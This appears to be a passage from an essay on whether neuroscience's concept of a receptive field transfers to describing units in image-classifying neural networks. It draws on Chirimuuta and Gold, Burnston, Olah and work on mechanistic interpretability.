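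A cell usually keeps its preferred orientation when feedback is lost, so the evidence on orientation mostly suggests that feedback modulates the cell's responses without setting its preference. Other properties are less stable. Colour preference can change in active mice, and a receptive field can move after damage to the retina.

A receptive field can also change with the stimulus without any influence from elsewhere. Chirimuuta and Gold describe work by Bair and Movshon on direction-selective cells in macaque V1 and the motion area MT. These cells add up motion over a longer time when a grating moves slowly. Bair and Movshon concluded that a cortical cell may have no single receptive field profile. But any cell with a nonlinear response can behave differently for different stimuli, just as a network unit's gradient map changes from image to image although its weights stay the same. Such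 variation is therefore weak evidence that a cell depends on the whole system.

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, goes much further than Chirimuuta and Gold. Pak cites cells whose receptive fields move with the animal's arm, or with a tool it is using, and questions whether animals have any representations independent of action. In one illustration, a cell responds to vertical edges 40 degrees to the right when the arm is centred and 60 degrees to the right when the arm reaches right. Pak accepts that the evidence is not conclusive.

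Even if it were, this cell could still have a stable description. If the arm moved 20 degrees, the cell would respond to edges 40 degrees to the right of the arm both before and after the move. An experimenter who never moved the arm would find the right place but describe it relative to the wrong reference point.

### Five responses to a variable receptive field

A description may fail under new conditions, but that possibility supports little unless such failures are common. Chirimuuta and Gold report mixed evidence from V1. In two studies, maps made with natural images resembled the elongated fields that physiologists had found with gratings. But when David, Vinje and Gallant fitted some models to natural stimuli and others to gratings, each model worked best on new stimuli of the kind it was fitted to. So the general shape of a field can evidently stay similar across kinds of stimuli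 even when a model fitted to one kind predicts responses to another less accurately.

Chirimuuta and Gold considered five ways for vision science to respond. They thought it was too early to commit to one, because more experiments were needed to confirm that the classical concept had failed.

The most conservative option is to extend the concept of a receptive field, as Heeger did with normalisation. His formula explains much of the suppression in V1, but not why a stimulus outside the field sometimes strengthens a response. This kind of description is exact in a network with global gates, because each gate only scales its channel.

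Physiologists could instead accept separate models for different kinds of stimulus or task, as many do in practice. Chirimuuta and Gold consider this a poor ideal because separate models do not explain why a cell responds differently to different stimuli. They expect that once someone can explain the differences, the models will become parts of a single theory. This is roughly what happened with unit 113 in AlexNet, where the description "lines at one tilt", which was based on photographs, also explained the responses to drawn shapes.

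Adopting natural images as the standard would suit the aim of understanding vision in the real world. In the worst case, it would mean repeating forty years of experiments. It would also mean giving up the hope that a full description of a cell will predict its response to any stimulus. Natural stimuli leave things out too. In *Computational neuroscience and localized neural function* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Burnston discusses a model of MT cells fitted to their responses to films with added moving objects. The films contained none of the differences between the two eyes' views that normally indicate depth, so the model could not show how the cells respond to those differences.

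The images a classifier was trained on are an obvious standard for judging a description of one of its units. But people also use classifiers on other images, where a description that holds for the training images may fail.

Chirimuuta and Gold quote Bair's prediction that circuits will replace the receptive field as the main way of describing what V1 cells do. The receptive field would then be "an emergent property that changes with the statistics of the input". Describing cells by their circuit works best if the circuit is stable. V1's circuit may not be, because V1 receives feedback from other areas. A trained network's circuit is more stable because its weights are fixed.

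The most radical proposal is to separate computer vision from physiology, so that the parts of a computational model no longer have to correspond to single neurons. Chirimuuta and Gold favour this to some extent, because researchers know so little about how the brain carries out visual computations. The proposal also weakens the argument for applying the lesson from neuroscience to networks, because if the parts of a model need not correspond to cells, evidence about cells is a poor guide to units. Researchers have to test the units themselves.

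### Making the context part of the description

Burnston would keep local descriptions but include the conditions under which they hold. In an essay for the blog iCog, he calls this view contextualism and applies it to MT, which textbooks describe as the area that represents motion. More than 93 per cent of MT cells also represent rough distance from the viewer, and many do so even when nothing is moving. Their tuning for distance is independent of their tuning for motion. Burnston concludes that MT represents motion in some contexts and depth in others, and that its description should be a list of functions, each with its contexts, that researchers can add to.

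He accepts that researchers cannot use such a list to predict with certainty what MT will do in a new situation. But they can start from the hypothesis that it will do something it already does in other situations. An experiment may confirm this, show that MT plays no part, or reveal a new function to add to the list.

This would work for units as well, but a researcher can explain away any failed prediction by adding another entry. To make "responds to curves in photographs" testable, the researcher has to say which photographs count before running the test.

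Some philosophers hope to avoid lists by describing what a brain area computes instead of what it represents. Burnston replies that no single model covers everything MT does. Computations general enough to cover it all, such as summation and normalisation, apply to nearly every brain area, so they do not distinguish between areas. Similarly, "a weighted sum followed by rectification" describes every unit in a plain convolutional layer, whatever the image, so it does not distinguish between units.

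The concept of a receptive field can be useful even if cells have no fixed receptive fields. Venturelli (2021), in *Conceptual Change in Visual Neuroscience*, argues that the concept's main contribution was to give early vision research a "problem agenda", which structured experiments and helped bring different sciences together. Venturelli thinks this account also fits the concept's later history, in which it has become less definite and less central. The label "curve detector" was similarly useful in InceptionV1, where it led researchers to test angles, sort photographs and examine the weights.

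### Access to brains and networks

Networks share only part of the brain's dependence on context, because earlier images and later layers don't affect a unit in an ordinary image network. Researchers can measure the remaining dependence much more easily in a network than in a brain.

Chris Olah, one of the researchers who wrote *Zoom In*, lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), while admitting that he knows little about actual neuroscience. Barrett and colleagues make a similar comparison and add the last row of this table:

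| | Visual cortex | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A limited number of cells and stimuli, with noise | Every unit, for millions of images, without noise |
| Connections | Hard to trace, and a wiring map would not give their strengths | Every weight is readable |
| Distinct elements in early vision | About 150 million cells in human V1 | About 1,000 in InceptionV1 |
| Intervention | Possible, but technically difficult | Any unit can take any value |
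| Returning to the same element | Experimenters soon lose the cell, and cells change | Always possible, in any laboratory with a copy |
| History | Mostly unknown | Every training image and the learning method are known |

InceptionV1 has few distinct units because units within a channel share weights. Olah estimates that this sharing often reduces the number of distinct units in early layers by a factor of ten thousand or more. Researchers in different places can also study the same unit, whereas physiologists cannot pass an interesting cell on to another laboratory. For example, Olah and his collaborators all know channel 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 as a car detector.

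Units can still be sensitive to context despite these advantages, but the advantages let a researcher who doubts a description run the same unit again with one thing changed, as Ro, Choi and Kim did when they shifted the crop of an image by one patch.

### What full access leaves open

A researcher can show a network any image repeatedly but cannot try every possible image. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands what networks learn, even though researchers have complete access to them and their parts are much simpler than a brain's. They conclude that better tools for recording from brains are "necessary, but not sufficient".

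Morcos and Leavitt think that people often mistake a striking picture of what drives a unit for understanding. People who see such a picture tend to assume that it is typical of the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network. Researchers could test all three assumptions but often don't. In one case they cite, a unit in a language network responded to the sentiment of a text (positive or negative), yet removing the unit had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

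They also warn that intuitions about one dimension can fail in many dimensions. Values drawn from a bell curve mostly lie near its centre. But if a point has n coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its distance from the centre is usually close to √n. With 10,000 coordinates, almost all points lie at a distance between 98 and 102 from the centre. The activity of a layer with thousands of units also has thousands of dimensions, so what seems obvious from plotting one unit's activity may be wrong for the whole layer.

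Researchers with complete access to a network still have to choose which parts of it to describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists explain living things in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. The paper proposes judging a division of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

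By that standard, single units are sometimes a poor choice. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) reports that in AlexNet, principal components, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most, are significantly easier to interpret than units and strongly affect how the network functions. Other directions can be worse than single units, since random mixtures of AlexNet's channels matched far fewer concepts than the channels themselves. And an engineer who wants to shrink a network by deleting whole channels needs to know what single channels do.

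Williams and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "feature". The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a channel's activity, and the content is what it stands for, such as a curve. According to the account they draw on, activity represents curves only if its function is to carry information about curves and so help produce appropriate behaviour. A response map cannot establish whether activity has this function, as the example of the snow units showed.

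A map alone cannot establish what a unit represents, even if the unit responds identically in every context. The argument from neuroscience reaches a similar conclusion, but its premises support only the weaker claim that researchers should not rely on a map under untested conditions.

### Whether circuits rescue local descriptions

Circuit researchers try to work out what units do from the connections between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the binary code and the network's architecture as the machine that runs it. The binary code contains the whole program, but a reader still has to work out what its variables mean, which may be why complete access to a network has not led to complete understanding.

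In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks much as biologists study organisms, by working out how the parts function together. They cite Freiesleben's finding that neither feature visualization nor Network Dissection is enough to show a part's functional role.

One of their examples nevertheless relies on descriptions of single units. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image did not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

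The account of the curve detectors also needs local descriptions, namely those of the earlier edge channels. In return, the weights can show when the description of the later unit holds. Suppose a unit computes

r = max(0, 2c − t)

where c measures how clear a curve is, from 0 to 1, and t measures the texture around it and never exceeds 1.5. A perfectly clear curve always activates the unit, because 2 − 1.5 is still positive. A faint curve with c = 0.5 activates it only if t is below 1. Here the circuit rescues the description "responds to curves" and adds a precise limit.

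In other cases, the circuit account replaces the local description. The gated unit described earlier responded more strongly to vertical lines in a street scene and to horizontal lines in a picture of the sea. It adds vertical and horizontal lines in proportions set by the whole image, so no single preferred orientation is correct for both pictures. A researcher would have reason to suspect this after reading the weights and gates, but not after mapping the unit only in street scenes.

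Working out a unit's circuit takes much longer than mapping its responses. Kästner and Crook accept that their approach may need far more time and labour than applying ready-made methods. For most units, researchers will therefore have a response map long before they have a circuit to check it against.
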